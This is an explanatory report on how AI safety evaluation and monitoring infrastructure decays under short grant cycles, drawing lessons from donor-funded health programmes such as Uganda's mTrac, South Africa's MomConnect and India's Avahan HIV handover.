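# Sustaining AI safety evaluation and monitoring infrastructure beyond short grant cycles

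## What AI evaluation and monitoring infrastructure is, who pays for it, and how it decays

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Evaluation infrastructure is the software, test sets, computing, data and staff that many such tests share, and monitoring infrastructure is the systems that record incidents, trends or behaviour over time. AI developers, governments and outside researchers rely on this infrastructure, for instance when they judge whether a new model is safe to release. Philanthropic grants and short contracts pay for much of it. They usually last three years or less, but the need for testing continues after they end. A similar problem arose in global health, where donors paid for many mobile-phone health pilots in countries such as Uganda and South Africa, and many of the pilots ended when the grants did.

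### The parts of the infrastructure

A framework is the software that runs tests. It gives the model each task and any tools the task allows, records what happens and computes a score, so that nobody has to rewrite this code for every test. One example is Inspect, which the UK government's AI Security Institute built and released as open-source code. Inspect Evals is a library of ready-made tests built on Inspect. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of maintaining that library, which by then held more than 70 evaluations, from science questions to hacking exercises.

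A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Cybench, for example, is a set of hacking puzzles, the hardest of which take people days to solve. According to a 2025 call for proposals from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the British and American government institutes both used Cybench to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

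An incident database is a running record of things that have gone wrong. The AI Incident Database collects public reports, mostly from the news, of harm involving AI systems. It goes out of date unless someone keeps reading new reports and adding them.

The infrastructure also includes the evaluators, whose skill affects the results. METR is a nonprofit whose staff test how far AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own. Open Philanthropy notes that when METR evaluated OpenAI's o1-preview, the model did significantly better after the team changed its scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model act step by step. A less practised team could have run the same tasks and concluded that the model was less capable.

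### Who pays, and how a project grant works

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main donors to AI safety work of every kind, including evaluation. Its figures are often best guesses, but the largest donor is so far ahead that some error would not change the overall picture. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $409 million in 2025, and the next donor on the list gave about $60 million. Governments pay for some of the infrastructure directly, as Britain does with Inspect. Companies also contribute. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million that AI developers and philanthropies set up in late 2023. The fund supports separate projects, such as a University of Illinois study of the hacking risk from AI agents.

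Total funding is growing fast. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the organisation's 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million, and Manifund puts the 2025 figure at $351 million. So a general shortage of money probably doesn't threaten the infrastructure in late 2026, and the form in which the money arrives looks like the bigger problem.

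Most of the funding arrives as project grants, which pay for a stated piece of work over a fixed period. The 2025 call from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has closed, is typical. It offered $0.2 million to $5 million over six months to two years. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, which the funder thought should take no more than an hour. If that went well, they wrote a full proposal, which took two to six hours, and a staff member then investigated the project and settled the plan and budget with them. After approval and payment, Coefficient Giving may ask for occasional updates, but by default it requires no formal written reports. If the grant is eligible for renewal, it opens a new investigation as the end date approaches. More conventional funders require a final report. The Ontario Trillium Foundation in Canada holds back part of the money until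 its staff have approved that report, and then closes the grant, according to its page *What happens during your grant?*

These steps tend to leave upkeep underfunded, though nobody designed them to, because an application has to describe work that ends and upkeep is ongoing. Open Philanthropy set five necessary criteria for a new benchmark: relevance to catastrophic risk, a focus on AI agents, construct validity (the test measures what it is supposed to measure), difficulty, and good scientific practice. It added four optional ones. None of the nine concerns who will fix the benchmark after the grant. The funder also invited work on shared tools, so infrastructure was eligible, but its examples included extending Inspect and porting existing evaluations to it, which are also jobs that can be finished.

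Limits on indirect costs, the shared expenses such as administration and computing support that belong to no single project, tighten budgets further. Coefficient Giving caps them at 10% of direct costs for universities and typically at 15% for other organisations, according to its *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions*. Invest in Open Infrastructure's *The state of open infrastructure grant funding* (2025) puts American universities' usual rates at 30 to 70%. A maintainer's salary can still be budgeted as a direct cost, but only if the funder agrees that maintenance is the project.

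Core funding, which an organisation can spend on whatever running costs it chooses, avoids most of this. Coefficient Giving offers some. Its call for AI governance work, *Request for Proposals*, which had a January 2026 deadline, allowed general support for organisations as well as projects, but those grants also typically ran for one or two years.

### Direct and adjacent support

People who run research data repositories have dealt with this problem for longer, and they distinguish direct support, which goes to the infrastructure, from adjacent support, which goes to its users. Adjacent support cannot pay for upkeep because the repository never receives it. Invest in Open Infrastructure, a nonprofit that studies such infrastructure, sorted 641 grants from 2001 to 2024 and found $191.7 million in direct support and $339.7 million in adjacent support. Nearly two-thirds of the direct money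 went to research and development and only 20% to operations. On those figures, roughly $38 million out of about $550 million, or 7%, paid for keeping things running.

Projects that relied on Dryad, a platform where scientists publish their datasets, received $44.4 million in grants over the period, while Dryad itself received $7.4 million. The US National Science Foundation provided nearly all of the $44.4 million. Yet Dryad costs less than $2 million a year to run, according to Jennifer Gibson and Kaitlin Thaney in *Who Will Keep Research Data Infrastructure Open and Running?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026).

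Invest in Open Infrastructure treats a high ratio of this kind as a sign of good value, since a little direct money makes a lot of research possible. Gibson and Thaney see it as a warning, because each new project adds to the load without bringing resources to support it. Both readings can be true. But the ratio exaggerates how much research depends on the repository, because it includes a project's full grant even if the project only deposits a dataset there.

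The same distinction between direct and adjacent support applies to AI evaluation. A university group's grant to run Cybench on new models is adjacent support, and none of it reaches whoever answers the bug reports. Direct support can also miss the upkeep. Abbas and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute paid for the development and maintenance of Inspect Evals, while Open Philanthropy supported the coordination of volunteers who add new benchmarks in five-week cohorts. The new benchmarks are welcome, but each one adds to the maintainers' work.

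### Five kinds of decay

Nearly 200 research data repositories have closed permanently in the past 25 years, more than half of them since 2018, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Closures are easy to notice, but evaluation infrastructure can also deteriorate while it is still nominally running, and the remedy depends on the cause.

An evaluation depends on other people's code packages, datasets hosted on other people's servers, and the interfaces through which companies sell access to their models. Any of these can change at short notice. The test may then crash or, worse, keep running and give a different score. Abbas and colleagues check for wrong scores by running leading models on part of each test and comparing the results with the reference version, with a tolerance of 5%. Larger gaps are fairly common because the original authors often leave out the exact settings, and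 someone then has to investigate. Someone also has to repeat the manual checks whenever an evaluation's code changes. This work is tedious and takes skill, and funding can pay for it.

**Lost validity.** A benchmark can stop being informative even if its code still works. Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, inflates the model's score. Saturation occurs when the leading models score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical noise in their scores. It found that 29 of 60 language benchmarks were saturated, and that older benchmarks were saturated more often.

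A benchmark can saturate within a grant cycle or two. LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, received money through Open Philanthropy's November 2023 call. By early 2025 Open Philanthropy was citing it as a benchmark at or near saturation, because one model had matched or beaten humans in two of its five categories. That isn't enough under the stricter definition of Akhtar and colleagues, since models can pass human level and still differ measurably from one another. Maintenance does not restore a saturated test, so somebody has to write a harder one. Project grants pay for that kind of new work, so the complaint that grants neglect upkeep applies less to benchmarks than to software.

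**Lost staff.** People on fixed-term money have good reason to look for other jobs before it runs out, and what they know about a test's quirks tends to leave with them. Some evidence that dedicated staff time matters comes from a different field, hospital care in Canada. *Examining sustainability in a hospital setting* (Campbell, Pieters and colleagues, 2011) looked at six hospitals that had adopted the same programme to help patients stop smoking. In four of them, activity had risen above its starting level, and all four had a coordinator who spent between 10% and 100% of their time on the programme. Activity had fallen in the other two, which had either no coordinator or one who handled only the automated follow-up calls. Six hospitals are too few to settle much, and a hospital that cares about a programme may both appoint a coordinator and do better for other reasons. Still, 10% of one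 person's time is a small commitment if it makes even part of that difference.

**Lost access.** Evaluators need access to the AI system, and the developer decides who gets it, so even a team with long-term funding could lose access at short notice. Outside evaluators already work with limited time and access, which Open Philanthropy blames for rushed and uncertain results. It expects the problem to get worse as companies tighten security to prevent model theft.

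Users who have relied on a stale or faulty source are slow to come back. Lennox, Maher and Reed (2018) note in *Navigating the sustainability landscape* that when healthcare improvement schemes fail to last, staff, patients and the public think less of such schemes in general and lose enthusiasm for the next one. Decay in a monitoring system may also be mistaken for improved safety. If the volunteers who maintain an incident database leave, the number of recorded incidents falls, and readers can't tell from the count whether AI systems became safer or people stopped recording incidents.

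### What it means for a programme to last

Health researchers have argued for decades about what "sustainability" means, and their debate is useful here because loose use of the word hides real disagreements. Campbell and colleagues set out a three-part definition from the evaluation researcher Mary Ann Scheirer, in which a programme may continue its activities, its benefits, or the capacity it built in a community. Lennox and colleagues reviewed 62 published approaches to sustainability in healthcare and found that 86% included continued activities in their definitions, 44% included continued benefits and 19% included capacity. Many approaches used more than one definition.

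The preference for activities is understandable because they are the easiest to count, but it can mislead badly, since an activity can continue after its benefit has gone. Lennox and colleagues give the example of the DARE programme, which American schools went on teaching although studies had found that it did little to prevent or reduce drug use. An AI counterpart would be a leaderboard that its owners keep updating for a benchmark every leading model has saturated. Conversely, a team may retire its benchmark but keep the capacity, in people and methods, to build the next one. Capacity is arguably the most important of the three senses for AI evaluation, because tests stop being useful so quickly. Health researchers have used it least, although it does appear in health policy. *Sustainability of public health interventions* quotes a US Agency for International Development definition that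 centres on the capacity to maintain services once an outside donor's major support has ended.

Sustainability is also a matter of degree. Campbell and colleagues summarise a 1998 framework by Shediac-Rizkallah and Bone, who advise anyone using the word to specify what is to continue, through whom, how much of it and by when.

Institutionalisation is a narrower idea. *The Avahan Transition* (Ozawa, Singh and colleagues, 2016), a study of an HIV prevention programme in India, defines it as the extent to which a programme's original systems become part of an organisation's procedures and behaviour after a handover. In practice, those systems become part of the routine rules, budget and staffing of a body that will outlive the grant. An institutional owner is the body with the duty, authority and budget to keep the programme running. Many open-source projects have people with the authority to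 change the code but no duty or budget to do so. In the Indian case, the government became the owner when it took over funding and management from the Gates Foundation. Ownership does not guarantee institutionalisation, since a new owner may keep a service going but drop the old way of providing it.

### Four questions for every case

Arrangements as different as a ministry's health software and a nonprofit's benchmark become comparable once the same questions apply to both:

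- Who pays the running costs?
- Who has the duty to keep the thing going?
- Who holds the code, the data and the skills?
- What happened when funding stopped or changed?

The answers to the first three questions are often different bodies. The last question tests how sound the arrangement was, since a project whose funding has never faltered may be sound or just lucky.

The idea that the experience of health programmes carries over to AI is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. A health ministry can usually take over a clinic programme, but few bodies have a standing duty to maintain a benchmark. A benchmark may also stop being useful within two years, whereas a clinic can offer much the same service for decades. The health evidence has weaknesses as well. Ozawa and colleagues cite a review of 125 studies of what happened to health programmes after their initial implementation,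 which found that programmes more often survived in part than in full. Most of those studies were retrospective, few used rigorous methods, and the large majority came from rich countries. The parallel is most plausible for broken software and departing staff, because those problems start with a lack of money. If AI evaluation fails mainly because tests become saturated and access is withdrawn, the history of donors leaving health programmes will explain little of that failure.

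## Mobile health pilots in Uganda and South Africa

As mobile phones spread through poorer countries in the 2000s, donors and charities began funding small trials of phone-based health services, a field known as mHealth. In some trials, patients received text messages reminding them to take HIV drugs, and in others, clinic staff reported medicine shortages by text. *Establishing Standards to Evaluate the Impact of Integrating Digital Health* (Labrique, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2018) dates the boom to about 2005 to 2010 and reports that many projects set out only to show that an idea was feasible, with little thought for what a national service would need. Few became national services. People in the field use the term "pilotitis" for the buildup in a country of small, donor-funded trials that nobody extends, including some that seemed to work.

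### The word and a much-repeated number

The word "pilotitis" did not start with phones or foreign aid. For *Collaborative review of pilot projects to inform policy*, Kuipers, Humphreys and colleagues (2008) searched the web for the word, and the first ten results included health service documents from the UK House of Commons, the Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Assembly and the Australian Senate. Britain and Australia pay for their own health systems, so dependence on foreign donors can't be the only cause of the problem.

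By 2010 people in mobile health were using the word too. Camfield (2010), in *My top take-aways from #mHS10, the mHealth Summit 2010*, credits Christopher Bailey of the World Health Organization with finally raising the problem on stage, at a conference where Camfield had seen many text-message pilots presented as new. Uganda became the standard example. The World Bank's *ICTs to transform health in Africa* maps more than 50 pilots in the country and predicts that most will never grow beyond the pilot stage, because their designers had not planned for scale or for compatibility with other systems.

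*Scaling Up mHealth* (Tomlinson, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues, 2013) reports that approximately 23 of Uganda's 36 mHealth initiatives in 2008 and 2009 never got past the pilot phase. Tomlinson and colleagues did not count the projects themselves, and appear to have taken the figure from a 2011 report by J. Lemaire for an organisation called Advanced Development for Africa. That report could have followed the projects for about three years at most, and some tools take much longer to find a permanent home. Tomlinson and colleagues also don't explain why the 23 stopped. The figure is reasonable evidence that most Ugandan pilots stayed small, but it doesn't show how many deserved to grow.

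### The 2012 moratorium

In January 2012 Uganda's Ministry of Health halted new eHealth projects that lacked administrative approval until it had written policy guidelines, according to James Zere, writing for the Ugandan health-rights organisation CEHURD. Some later accounts, such as *E-Learning for Medical Education in Sub-Saharan Africa and Low-Resource Settings*, describe a halt to all mHealth initiatives. Zere's version is more likely to be right, because he gives the directive's reference number and the ministry let a few projects expand while the directive was in force.

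According to *Beyond pilotitis* (Huang, Blaschke and Lucas, 2017), a project had to be able to exchange data with other systems, have a prospect of lasting, and follow the ministry's existing rules on computing and data to win approval. In practice, according to *A Ugandan mHealth Moratorium Is a Good Thing* (McCann, 2012), its data had to be able to feed DHIS2, the free health information software that the ministry had adopted as its national database. McCann, a technology specialist at UNICEF Uganda, illustrated the old way of working with two imaginary projects that track medicine stocks, one on Samsung phones in Moroto and one on BlackBerries in Gulu, which probably couldn't share their data. He told the big aid agencies to stop including a line for their own branded software in grant budgets.

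Some of McCann's readers had doubts. One described a remote district, in another East African country, that had to replace a regional system it used well with an unfinished version of the national one, which the staff neither trusted nor knew how to use. The reader also worried that approval would depend on personal connections and that the burden would drive out small, inventive groups.

The moratorium did not end the proliferation of pilots. In January 2015 the ministry was still consulting on eHealth policy, and *A mixed methods approach to prioritizing components of Uganda's eHealth environment* (Mukooyo et al., 2015) describes an agreed policy as one of the conditions for lifting the ban. In 2023 the government was again calling for an end to pilots, which would hardly have been necessary if the first ban had worked. *Moving From e-Chaos to Uganda's New Digital Health Strategy* (ICTworks,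 2023) counts more than 50 pilots over the previous decade, many of them now redundant, and attributes this to partners' reluctance to connect their projects to national systems. That figure is close to the number on the old map, so the article may be repeating an older count.

### How mTrac passed to the ministry

mTrac was one of the few projects that the ministry approved for expansion. Each week health workers use their own phones to text figures on notifiable diseases, malaria treatment and stocks of malaria drugs to a central database. The Foundation for Innovative New Diagnostics piloted the system in two districts in 2009 and 2010. In 2011 DFID, then the British government's aid department, proposed expanding it nationwide within a year. The rollout took slightly longer than that. About 1,000 facilities in 28 districts had started by March 2012, and a year later mTrac had reached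 every government facility in all 112 districts. By June 2015, with most private and charitable clinics added, it covered about 4,400 sites.

mTrac's designers made it easy for the ministry to accept. They built it around the ministry's existing reporting forms and left any improvement of the forms for later. They also connected it to DHIS2. The texts arrive at the ministry's own Resource Centre, district staff check them, and ministry officials handle the complaints that the public sends to a free hotline. In 2015 the ministry put mTrac and DHIS2 under a single name. The system's promoters also persuaded it to turn an existing unit into a Division of Health Information, with properly skilled staff.

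The ministry was responsible for mTrac and held its data, but the transfer of costs was less complete. International donors paid most of the roughly $4.5 million needed to start mTrac. Huang and colleagues report that the ministry then took over some of the running costs, mainly internet connections and software maintenance, but not the cost of the text messages that mTrac depends on.

Upkeep also included training, because staff needed a new round of it after every change to the national reporting system. Reporting usually dropped until they caught up. After changes in the first quarter of the 2015/16 financial year, 39 of the 112 districts had reporting rates below 50%. Two quarters later, only three did. A grant that covered only the software and the first round of training would not have paid for the retraining.

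People who worked at UNICEF wrote much of this history, so it calls for some caution. Sean Blaschke, who co-wrote *Beyond pilotitis* with two others, worked there, as did McCann, and UNICEF had developed the open-source framework on which mTrac runs. The coverage figures are fairly easy to verify, but the benefits are harder to establish. Shortages of the main malaria drugs fell from 25% to 14% over 18 months after mTrac arrived, but Huang and colleagues give no comparison with places that lacked it. The system lasted for at least some years. SDSN TReNDS's *Data sharing via SMS strengthens Uganda's health system*, a 2018 case study, reports 10,000 to 16,000 messages a week.

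### MomConnect, a national service on donor money

MomConnect sends health information by text message to pregnant women and new mothers in South Africa, and runs a helpdesk for their questions and complaints. The health minister at the time saw a small text-message pilot, wanted his own version, and launched it nationally in 2014. For *Multiple pathways to scaling up and sustainability* (2021), Swartz, LeFevre and colleagues interviewed 32 officials, donors, technologists and academics about MomConnect and three other digital tools. Many of them traced MomConnect's growth to the minister. Two other people mattered almost as much: a deputy director-general who read weekly emails on registrations and complaints, and a full-time adviser who ran the task team. Both stayed while ministers and funding changed.

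The government led, but the money came largely from outside funders, including PEPFAR (the US government's HIV programme), the US Agency for International Development, UNICEF, the Johnson & Johnson Foundation and Elma Philanthropies. Three local partner organisations provided much of the technical skill. One ran registration and messaging, one designed the platform, and one connected it to DHIS2.

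Swartz and colleagues say that MomConnect reaches a significant proportion of women, but they give no number. Its potential reach is wide because the service works on any phone and nearly all pregnant women attend public antenatal clinics, where staff can sign them up. But a technology company's representative estimated that a quarter of attempted registrations failed. Overworked clinic staff often wrote women's details on paper and entered them later in batches. This made errors more likely and was hard to reconcile with a privacy law that requires consent from the woman's own phone.

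The interviews point to two more serious threats. Network operators charge for every message, and the cost stayed high even after a donor eventually negotiated a discount. South Africa's Treasury also wants evidence of value for money before it commits to paying, and MomConnect had little. One official said that the decision to go national "wasn't evidence based" and called it gut feel. The rush to make MomConnect a national service made it harder to move onto the public budget.

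American aid cuts in 2025 put part of MomConnect's funding at risk, since two of its main funders were US government bodies. The study by Swartz and colleagues shows how exposed the programme was, but it predates the cuts, so it can't show whether another funder stepped in or the messages stopped.

By contrast, an older tool in the same study, the Perinatal Problem Identification Programme, stayed in use for over two decades with only small sums from outside donors. South African clinicians have used this software since the 1990s to review the deaths of babies around birth. It lasted because doctors and midwives found it useful in arguing for better care, and the health department endorsed it in 2012. But clinicians' enthusiasm did not pay for modern software. At the time of the interviews, the developers were still only planning an upgrade, and the programme did not exchange data with DHIS2.

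*Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa* credits the national reach of mTrac and MomConnect to government ownership, simple technology and a good fit with existing reporting systems. That seems to explain how they grew, but not who pays for them a decade after launch.

### How a pilot that works can still end

The problems begin with separate donors, each with its own purpose and its own spending to account for. South Africa's health department wanted CommCare, an app for community health workers, to cover every condition those workers deal with. PEPFAR, which was paying, had money for HIV and had to report to the US Congress on how it was spent. Both aims were reasonable, but the design had to serve both.

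Projects funded by separate donors tend to end up with incompatible systems, because each project picks software and devices to suit its own budget and reports. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, noted in 2012 that pilots across Asia and Africa often tested similar applications and left health departments confused. Combining the systems later is slow. McCann describes an IT professional at Uganda's ministry whose job was to move dozens of old databases into DHIS2.

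Then the grant runs out, and no budget line replaces it. A ministry that has never paid for a service may not know what it costs. Huang and colleagues point out that implementing agencies often leave out of their accounts the time their own staff gave free, equipment donated by manufacturers and discounts from phone companies, so the ministry would have to pay more than the pilot's accounts suggest. CommCare was approaching the end of its funding when Swartz and colleagues did their interviews, and a representative of its funder knew of no money beyond the following September.

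*Assessing core, e-learning, clinical and technology readiness to integrate telemedicine* reports that Uganda's public health facilities had few IT professionals, and attributes the shortage to turnover and redeployment. Pay probably makes it worse, since aid projects can often offer technical staff more than the government can, but the evidence for this cause is weaker than the evidence for the shortage. When a project closes, its developers have no government post to move into, so they leave. Some governments have guarded against this by insisting that CommCare's developers train public employees to change the app themselves, but South Africa did not.

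Uganda's moratorium fairly directly addressed the second step, incompatible systems. It could not create a budget line or a salary, which may be why even mTrac, the project that did everything the ministry asked, was only partly transferred to the government.

### When a pilot ought to end

All this assumes that the pilots were worth keeping, and many may not have been. *A tutorial on pilot studies* collects definitions of a pilot as a small test of methods that will be used on a larger scale if they work. Testing would be pointless if every pilot went national, so 23 endings out of 36 might be a healthy result. The more awkward question is whether the other 13 should have expanded. Tomlinson and colleagues wanted at least two good trials under controlled conditions and two in ordinary practice before a national launch, plus research on delivery and costs. In 2013 they knew of no mHealth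 intervention that met this standard. The standard may be too strict for technology that changes every few years, and Labrique and colleagues note that some researchers doubted whether randomised trials suited the field. But MomConnect went national because a minister believed in it, so survival is still a poor measure of merit.

A Ugandan tuberculosis project ended well in that its findings give anyone planning something similar a reason to do it differently or not at all. To help more people who lived with tuberculosis patients complete testing, researchers collected sputum samples at home and sent results by text message. A randomized comparison of households found no improvement in the number of people who completed testing or the number of cases found. *mHealth to improve implementation of TB contact investigation* explains that staff often did not deliver the intervention as planned,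 that its feasibility was mixed, and that it was expensive to start and maintain.

To judge whether a pilot's ending was useful or wasteful, it would help to know what question the pilot set out to answer and what result would have counted as failure, preferably from a document written before it began. It would also help to have a published result with the full running costs, and some sign that a ministry or a later project acted on it. A pilot was wasteful if it worked at a price the government could afford but closed because no one had arranged who would pay for it, or if it repeated a test already done in the next district. McCann adds that even a failed project's data should go into the national system, where it can still be used.

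For most of the Ugandan pilots, this information is hard to find. *Barriers and opportunities to implementation of sustainable e-Health programmes in Uganda* found only 48 relevant articles and reports, 23 of them on mHealth, and most of the applications were proofs of concept within charities' projects. Kuipers and colleagues partly solved this problem in Australia by combining published and unpublished reports with 52 interviews at six successful rural health projects. But they chose the projects from available documents, and they acknowledge that this may have favoured celebrated successes over pilots that closed without a report.

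## The handover of India's Avahan HIV programme and the wider record of donor exits

Avahan was a large HIV prevention programme in southern India for female sex workers and high-risk men who have sex with men. It was already working across several states when its funder, the Gates Foundation, began handing it over to the Indian government in 2009, unlike the mobile health pilots that nobody extended. The handover is also one of the few donor exits that researchers measured both before and after. Ozawa and colleagues surveyed local programmes around the time they changed hands and again 12 to 18 months later, and compared the services the programmes delivered before and after the handover.

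### How the government took over

The foundation originally paid for all of Avahan. Its staff managed grants and contracts with Indian and international charities, which hired smaller charities and community groups to run the local programmes. Peer educators counselled people at risk, and the programmes gave out condoms and referred people to government centres for HIV tests.

The government took over the local programmes in three rounds, in 2009, 2011 and 2012, each larger than the last. The 2011 round covered 27 programmes and the 2012 round covered 155. State AIDS agencies then paid for the programmes and supervised them under national rules on staffing, budgets and reporting. Most programmes continued in their original form. Others split because they were too large for the national rules or merged because they were too small, and some closed.

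The local groups presumably kept most of the skills. India's existing rules for this kind of programme helped, because the groups could find out in advance what they would have to change.

### Readiness, habits and results

Ozawa and colleagues measured readiness in 80 local programmes: all 27 from the 2011 round and a random 53 from the 2012 round. They scored each programme from 0 to 2 on 21 indicators, using interviews with managers and Avahan's own records. The indicators covered capacity (such as working links with government testing centres), alignment with the government's rules, and communication (such as whether staff knew about the handover and had helped to plan it). The researchers then dropped six indicators that fitted poorly with the rest, leaving a maximum score of 30. The average score was about 24. Programmes did best on adopting government staffing, budgets and reporting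 forms, and worst on switching to the government's medicine supply, partly because they still had old stock to use up.

The second survey covered 70 programmes and measured how far they had institutionalised Avahan's ways of working. Managers reported, for example, how often a community committee oversaw the programme and whether the state agency allowed exceptions to its rules. Nearly all the programmes still used data regularly to monitor their progress. Flexible budgets had almost disappeared, with an average score of 0.41 out of 2, and 54% of programmes had at least occasional cash-flow problems that affected their work.

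The readiness scale was more reliable than the institutionalisation scale. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of reliability that is higher when the items on a scale tend to rise and fall together, was 0.73 for readiness and 0.60 for institutionalisation. Researchers usually look for at least 0.7.

To see whether services had held up, the researchers compared the 12 months before the handover with the six months after it. Usable data came from 55 programmes for coverage, the share of the target population that peer educators contacted each month, and from 64 programmes for condom distribution. Coverage averaged about 74%, and programmes gave out about 38 condoms per person per month. Apart from a small dip in coverage in the first month, neither figure showed a clear change (p = 0.08 for coverage and 0.88 for condoms). The paper's abstract attaches a p-value below 0.01 to the statement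 that services held up, but that value comes from a test of whether the averages differed from zero, not whether they changed after the handover. The evidence for continuity is that no clear fall was visible, which is encouraging but weaker than the abstract's p-value suggests.

Programmes that were better prepared for the handover performed better after it. Each extra point on the readiness scale was associated with about 2.5 percentage points more coverage and about two more condoms distributed per person per month. Preparation itself may not have caused these differences, because well-run programmes tend to both prepare and perform well. Ozawa and colleagues partly address this by comparing each programme's results six months before and six months after the handover, which also favoured the better-prepared programmes. Alignment with government rules was most clearly linked to coverage,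 and communication to condom distribution. Capacity did not reliably predict either.

Institutionalisation did not reliably predict coverage or condom distribution, and readiness did not predict institutionalisation. The study leaves open whether a programme's old habits matter after a handover. Institutionalisation had a larger estimated effect on coverage than readiness did (3.1 points against 2.5), but the estimate was much less certain, as one would expect from a noisy scale and 55 programmes. The survey of habits also took place at least a year after the handover, whereas the results covered only the first six months, so the study could not test whether good habits help a programme to last.

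The two scales also conflicted, because readiness meant adopting the government's methods while institutionalisation meant keeping Avahan's. Switching to the government's supply system raised a programme's readiness score, but Ozawa and colleagues think it probably interrupted supplies, which lowered the institutionalisation score. They didn't measure how closely programmes had followed Avahan's methods before the handover, so a low institutionalisation score may not reflect a decline.

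Six months is also a short time to judge by, because some programmes look healthy when the donor leaves and deteriorate later. *The impacts of donor transitions on health systems in middle-income countries* (Huffstetler, Bandara and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened after the US Agency for International Development (USAID) left nutrition programmes in Kenya, Honduras, Bolivia and India. Child stunting stayed level or fell in most regions, but the share of mothers who kept feeding their children during illness, which had looked promising at the exit, dropped sharply within several years. The Avahan results are good evidence that a planned handover can avoid an immediate collapse and reasonable evidence that preparation helps, but they provide little evidence about how a programme will be doing five years later.

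### What usually survives

Avahan kept its main services but lost some of its working methods. *The sustainability of new programs and innovations* (Wiltsey Stirman, Kimberly and colleagues, 2012), the review of 125 studies that Ozawa and colleagues cite, also found that programmes survived in part more often than in full. Of 56 studies that tracked changes in a programme's activity, 19 found a decline, 17 an increase, 3 no change, and 17 mixed changes across components.

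Around half of the 125 studies relied on people's reports of their own work, and 65% never defined sustainability. Results were less encouraging in the sixteen studies that used independent observers or checked how faithfully staff followed the original method. Where these studies rated individual practitioners, fewer than half were still working to a high standard. Most of the 125 studies did not record whether new money had replaced the old, so the review can't show how much of the decline came from lost funding. Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues say it is hard to generalise about how much usually survives. Follow-up was still short a decade later. *Built to last*, a review of 124 studies published between 2011 and 2022, found only 29 that looked beyond five years.

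South Africa's Western Cape province shows that a careful handover can still disappoint. The US HIV programme PEPFAR had paid four local charities to support HIV treatment in the province's clinics, and planned to stop supporting services directly in 2012 or 2013. The provincial government began preparing early. Over two years it signed an agreement with its partners, built a database of PEPFAR posts and matched job grades and salaries to its own. The province had strong leadership and some of the best health outcomes in the country.

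For *Program sustainability post PEPFAR direct service support in the Western Cape*, Chiliza, Laing and colleagues (2021) compared retention, the share of HIV patients who stayed in care, at 61 of these clinics in 2007 to 2012 with retention in 2013 to 2015. They then chose 22 of the clinics for interviews, picking them to cover a wide range of circumstances. Retention had fallen by more than 5% in 14 of the 22, stayed within 5% in seven, and improved by more than 5% in one. Because of how the 22 were chosen, these figures don't show how common declines were across the province, and the researchers left the statistical results for all 61 to a separate paper. They also didn't compare the clinics with others that had never had PEPFAR support. Still, 14 declines in one of South Africa's best-prepared provinces are a reason not to treat Avahan as the normal case.

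The 43 interviews, conducted in 2018 and 2019, suggest why clinics differed. Managers in the more successful clinics had treated PEPFAR's staff as their own, giving them clear roles and training them in other kinds of care. One manager had a departing PEPFAR employee train a local colleague for six months before leaving. Clinic size also mattered, because large clinics could keep PEPFAR-trained staff on HIV work, while small clinics had to move them to whatever else needed doing, and their special skills went unused. However, interviewees were recalling events from five or more years earlier, and managers whose clinics did well may have overstated management's role.

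### Who takes over the salaries

The Western Cape government absorbed 78 PEPFAR posts, which were 40% of the clinical and administrative ones but only 13% of all PEPFAR posts in the province. A government can keep a donor's staff only if it has posts for them, and the same is true of the developers of mobile health pilots.

*The sustainability of public health programs following donor transition* (Zakumumpa, Ssegujja and colleagues, 2026) compares a maternal care programme in three western districts of Uganda with HIV care in two eastern ones. USAID paid for the maternal programme, Saving Mothers, Giving Life, from 2012 to 2016. PEPFAR withdrew from the two eastern districts between 2015 and 2017, when it moved its money to places with more HIV. In 2022 the researchers interviewed nearly 100 officials, health workers and donor representatives about what happened after the funding ended.

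In the west, people reported that the gains had lasted. District officials pointed to records showing that deaths of mothers and newborns had kept falling in all but one district. The maternal programme had paid its midwives and nurses on the same scale as government staff, which made it fairly easy for districts to take them on. Much of the rest of the money had gone into maternity wards, laboratories and ambulances, which remained useful. The charity that ran the programme had also said from the start that it would end after five years.

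PEPFAR's arrangements in the east were much harder to absorb. It paid for data clerks, counsellors and supply experts, whose jobs weren't in the government's staffing plans, and it paid senior staff several times the government rate. Follow-up visits to patients needed fuel and allowances every month. PEPFAR had discussed its departure with national officials, but one district team said it got only three months' notice. When the money stopped, the clerks and outreach workers left, and clinics lost touch with patients.

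However, the maternal programme was not handed over entirely to government. The World Bank, the Belgian government's aid agency, UNICEF and Save the Children all started or expanded maternal health projects in the western districts, and the charity that had run the original programme kept buying spare parts for hospital equipment. No new donor came to the eastern districts. The difference between the two programmes may largely reflect how easily each found another donor, rather than how well each prepared for independence. In *The impact of donor transition on continuity of maternal and newborn health* (Ssegujja, Namakula and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the western districts, 36 interviewees also credit successor grants and government money, and they mention drug shortages and the high cost of servicing equipment. The two papers come from the same project and months of fieldwork,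 so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

The evidence that HIV control got worse is also weaker than the interviews suggest. Officials in the east said HIV prevalence had risen from under 1% before PEPFAR left to 2.2% afterwards, but the paper links the later figure both to a national survey of 2016 and 2017 and to the end of 2020. If the survey date is right, the withdrawal had very little time to cause such a rise. Prevalence can also rise because treatment keeps people with HIV alive. The evidence that staff and outreach were lost is more convincing, since the people who describe the loss saw it happen.

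PEPFAR returned to both eastern districts in October 2020. Some officials had expected this, and a health ministry official thought the government had not filled the gap because it was counting on PEPFAR's return. If so, the government was right about PEPFAR, but patients suffered in the meantime. A recipient has little reason to find replacement money unless it believes the donor will leave.

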